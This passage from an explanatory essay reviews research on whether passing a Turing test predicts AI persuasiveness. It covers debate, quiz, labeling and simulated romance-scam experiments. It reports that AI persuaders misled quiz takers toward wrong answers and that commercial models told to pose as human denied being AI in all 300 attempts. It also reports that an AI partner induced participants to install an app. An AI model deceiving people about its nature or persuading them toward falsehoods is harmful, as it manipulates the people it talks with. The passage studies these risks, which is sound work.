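A single win is weak evidence even of this narrow ability to persuade, because ELIZA also wins about one game in four. GPT-4.5's full record rules out luck, but some other explanations remain possible however many games it wins. The human witness may be unconvincing. The interrogator may have a mistaken picture of AI, or may assume that everyone is human unless something looks badly wrong.

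| Possible explanation of a win | Two-party test | Three-party test |
|---|---|---|
| The interrogator assumes everyone is human | Raises the machine's pass rate | Has no effect |
| The human witness is unconvincing | Lowers only the human rate used for comparison | Can hand the machine the win |
| The interrogator has a mistaken picture of AI | Can raise the pass rate | Can raise the pass rate |

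The three-party design removes only people's habit of assuming that a stranger is human. This makes the pass rate a better measure of the machine but a less realistic measure of how well it would deceive people in a real fraud. People online aren't told that exactly one of the next two strangers they meet is a bot, so a real impostor benefits from that habit.

The 284 participants took turns as witnesses, so a few unconvincing people can't account for GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate. But the study doesn't seem to have rewarded witnesses for convincing the interrogator, so GPT-4.5 may have beaten people who weren't trying very hard. Some experiments on changing opinions have set a higher standard by using human persuaders who had years of training and could win cash prizes.

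What interrogators expect of AI can affect the result in both formats. GPT-4.5 may have won partly because interrogators expected a machine to write polished paragraphs. That would weaken the evidence that it is intelligent but barely affect the evidence that it is persuasive, since a swindler who exploits a common misconception has still deceived the victim. Dependence on expectations does limit how long the result will hold, and Jones and Bergen expect results to change quickly as people revise their ideas about machines and about each other.

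A long run of wins is strong evidence that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person with these interrogators at that time. It is much weaker evidence that it could fool a suspicious bank clerk, or the same students after a few more years of using chatbots.

### Changing opinions and actions

Researchers who study persuasion usually mean something much broader than convincing an interrogator that a machine is human. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as communication that "shapes, reinforces, or changes people's beliefs, attitudes, or behaviors". A Turing test tests only one belief, about who is typing. Few interrogators care much whether witness A or witness B is the human, whereas people often have reasons to keep their opinions about immigration, and giving to charity costs them money.

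Experiments have measured this broader power directly. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans hold ten-minute text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details. GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of stronger agreement with the opponent by 81% compared with a human who didn't have them. The estimated increase for GPT-4 without the details was 22%, which could be due to chance.

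The paper originally concluded that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that conclusion because the p-value was 0.07, not 0.04. GPT-4 with the details was still more persuasive than people, but the experiment doesn't establish that the details were the reason.

Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers more for correct answers and human persuaders more when quiz takers followed their advice. Each quiz had ten questions with two options each. The persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude.

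Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders didn't lose trust in this way. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over human persuaders, though it was better at misleading quiz takers. A Turing test in which each interrogator meets the machine only once can't show whether the machine's influence wears off.

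The largest of these experiments is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), led by Kobi Hackenburg and published in *Science*. It involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Models were most persuasive when told to provide information, and conversations with more checkable factual claims changed opinions more.

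In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested models with those instructions against progressively better human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic.

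| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The figure for AI is calculated from its reported leads over the other groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

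AI was also better at changing what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

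In other recent work, AI was also more persuasive than people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an experiment with real people in which OpenAI's o3 succeeded 66% of the time and human persuaders 45%. Older systems had no general lead over people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing intentions.

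Persuasion involves more than one ability. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. If success at changing opinions doesn't reliably predict success at changing actions, there is little reason to expect a verdict about who is human to predict either.

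### Does seeming human make a machine more persuasive?

A pass would still predict influence if people were persuaded *because* they took the machine for a person. The debate experiment is a first check on this, because Salvi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether their opponent had been a human or an AI. About three quarters of those who had faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, so it passed about 25% of the time, compared with 52% for human opponents. That gives a d′ of about 0.7, so GPT-4 clearly failed by the human baseline, yet it was at least as persuasive as the human opponents.

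Participants who thought they had debated an AI agreed with their opponent more, with odds about 37% higher. This is only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede a point to a machine, or they may take a good argument as a sign that a machine wrote it.

Hackenburg and colleagues' models normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, which no person could do. In one condition, the researchers limited the models to about the length and speed of the elite debaters' messages, some 50 words every minute and a half. Participants then rated the AI 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, but its effect on their opinions fell by 4.2 points, making it no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

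Seeming human probably didn't cause the loss. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness for both people and AI. Their accuracy mattered less, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

The persona behind GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate goes much further in the same direction, since its very short replies leave almost no room for facts. It works well for seeming human but would probably do little to change somebody's mind about immigration policy. Still, an AI can do both. When limited to human length and speed, AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters who had trained against it, and roughly twice as persuasive as ordinary people.

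#### Telling people who wrote the message

Researchers can also test whether seeming human matters by keeping the message the same and changing what people believe about its author. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

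The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. Messages labeled as AI-written moved people about one point less than those labeled as human-written, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The AI label may therefore have made the messages slightly less persuasive, but the interval excludes a reduction large enough to remove most of the effect. The data date from 2024, and few people had strong views about the policies.

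Studies of conversations have given mixed results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people against a belief they held, either a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. Introducing the model as an AI or as an "expert" made no difference, nor did giving it a human-like tone. However, the word "expert" only implied a human. In that group, 45% of participants later described their partner in terms that clearly meant a person, while 21% suspected an AI.

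In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 debate people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when the researchers introduced the model as an AI, and by about 13 when they introduced it as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The sample of 554 included a control group that discussed an unrelated topic.

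This is the best evidence that passing for human can make a machine more persuasive, but the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those who heard the cover story. The people who remained may have been easier to persuade. Including the doubters would shrink the gap from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had changed their minds only as much as the people who knew they were talking to an AI, and to less than 2 if they hadn't changed their minds at all (both figures calculated from the paper's results).

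The exclusions may not be the whole explanation, since Boissin and colleagues found no difference even after excluding people who suspected an AI. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and that distrust of chatbots has grown. Their participants thought the supposed human was more neutral than the AI, which seemed to explain much of the gap. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a model less persuasive when researchers made it seem politically biased. People may therefore care more about whether the speaker has an agenda than whether it is a machine.

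Earlier experiments also had mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) lists some in which an AI label made arguments seem less persuasive and others in which it had little effect. The results may differ partly because researchers measure persuasion in different ways. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match its effect on their views.

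Labels do matter for pictures. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence of an event only if somebody was there to take it, whereas an argument is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. A claim to be human is like the photograph in this way. A message saying that the writer is lonely and would like to meet has force only if a person wrote it.

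### Trust built over a week

Scams that begin with friendship or romance depend on that kind of message. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) compared an AI with human operators in a controlled version of such a scam. Participants joined what they were told was a study of how people form relationships online, and learned only afterwards that one of their two partners was an AI. An ethics board had approved the deception. Of the 32 people enrolled, 22 completed a week of text conversations with both partners. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

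Participants trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = 0.007). The AI did best on emotional trust and felt connection, while its lead on reliability was not significant. About 46% of participants (roughly 10 people) installed the app the AI suggested, and 18% (roughly 4 people) installed the one the human suggested.

Gressel and colleagues describe the difference in compliance as significant, but the counts make this doubtful. Every participant received both requests, so the significance test depends on the people who agreed to only one. A standard test for paired data gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and 0.18 if none of them did. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and people may simply have preferred one. The human operators were university staff with six hours of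 training, not experienced scammers.

During the week, hardly anyone concluded that they were talking to a machine. A few participants had doubts, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was a person after all. When the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. An interrogator in a three-party Turing test faces the same choice, and a machine that only two of 22 people took for the human would have a pass rate of 9%.

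Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since small oddities look like obvious clues once people know the answer. It may also matter that nobody had asked the participants to compare their partners while considering that one might be a machine. Either way, an AI that would probably fail a Turing test with these people kept their trust for a week.

### Impersonation, influence and "counterfeit people"

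A pass predicts fairly well how a model would do at one kind of impersonation, posing as a human stranger in a short text chat. The interrogators who chose GPT-4.5 as the human were looking for a machine, while most people who answer a stranger's message are not. The impersonation also requires a model that will lie about being an AI. When Gressel and colleagues told three commercial models to keep up a human identity and asked them directly whether they were AI, none admitted it in 300 attempts.

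The week-long study suggests that a pass is a much stronger reason for concern than a failure is for reassurance. A bot that careful interrogators catch nine times out of ten may still deceive people who have no reason to be careful.

The prediction is weaker for other kinds of impersonation. Someone pretending to be a victim's brother has to know things that someone pretending to be a generic teenager doesn't, and the program in the Personal Imitation Game lost to the real person in most rounds. A victim with money to lose may ask for a phone call or check the story with someone else. Impostors also have to reach their victims, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to make that harder by verifying users' identities.

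Cost matters too. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from scam compounds between late 2024 and 2025. All of them said they used AI in their daily work, for instance to translate messages, but none reported a scam that ran from start to finish without human operators. The interviewees said the forced labour of trafficked people was still cheaper.

We can learn far less from a pass about influence in general. GPT-4 changed opinions in debates where most people recognised it as an AI, and the most persuasive models wrote faster and at greater length than any person could. Where seeming human did help, as in the COVID-19 conversations, it added to an effect the model already had when it was open about being an AI. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can change votes or raise donations should measure those outcomes directly, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with donations. Seeming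 human may matter mainly because people who would refuse to discuss politics with a bot might discuss it with a stranger they took to be human.

Dennett, who had defended Turing's test, later warned about "counterfeit people", a term Jones and Bergen use for systems that can convincingly imitate humans. They expect such systems to replace people in jobs that consist of brief exchanges, and perhaps as friends and romantic partners. Companies that control these systems could gain power over the opinions of people who rely on the systems.

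Dennett's comparison with money identifies a harm that machines could do even if they persuade people only that they are human. Counterfeit notes make people doubt genuine ones, and counterfeit people could similarly reduce the value of real conversation. There is already some sign of such doubt in a study by Salvi and colleagues, where 48% of participants who had debated another person said their opponent was an AI.
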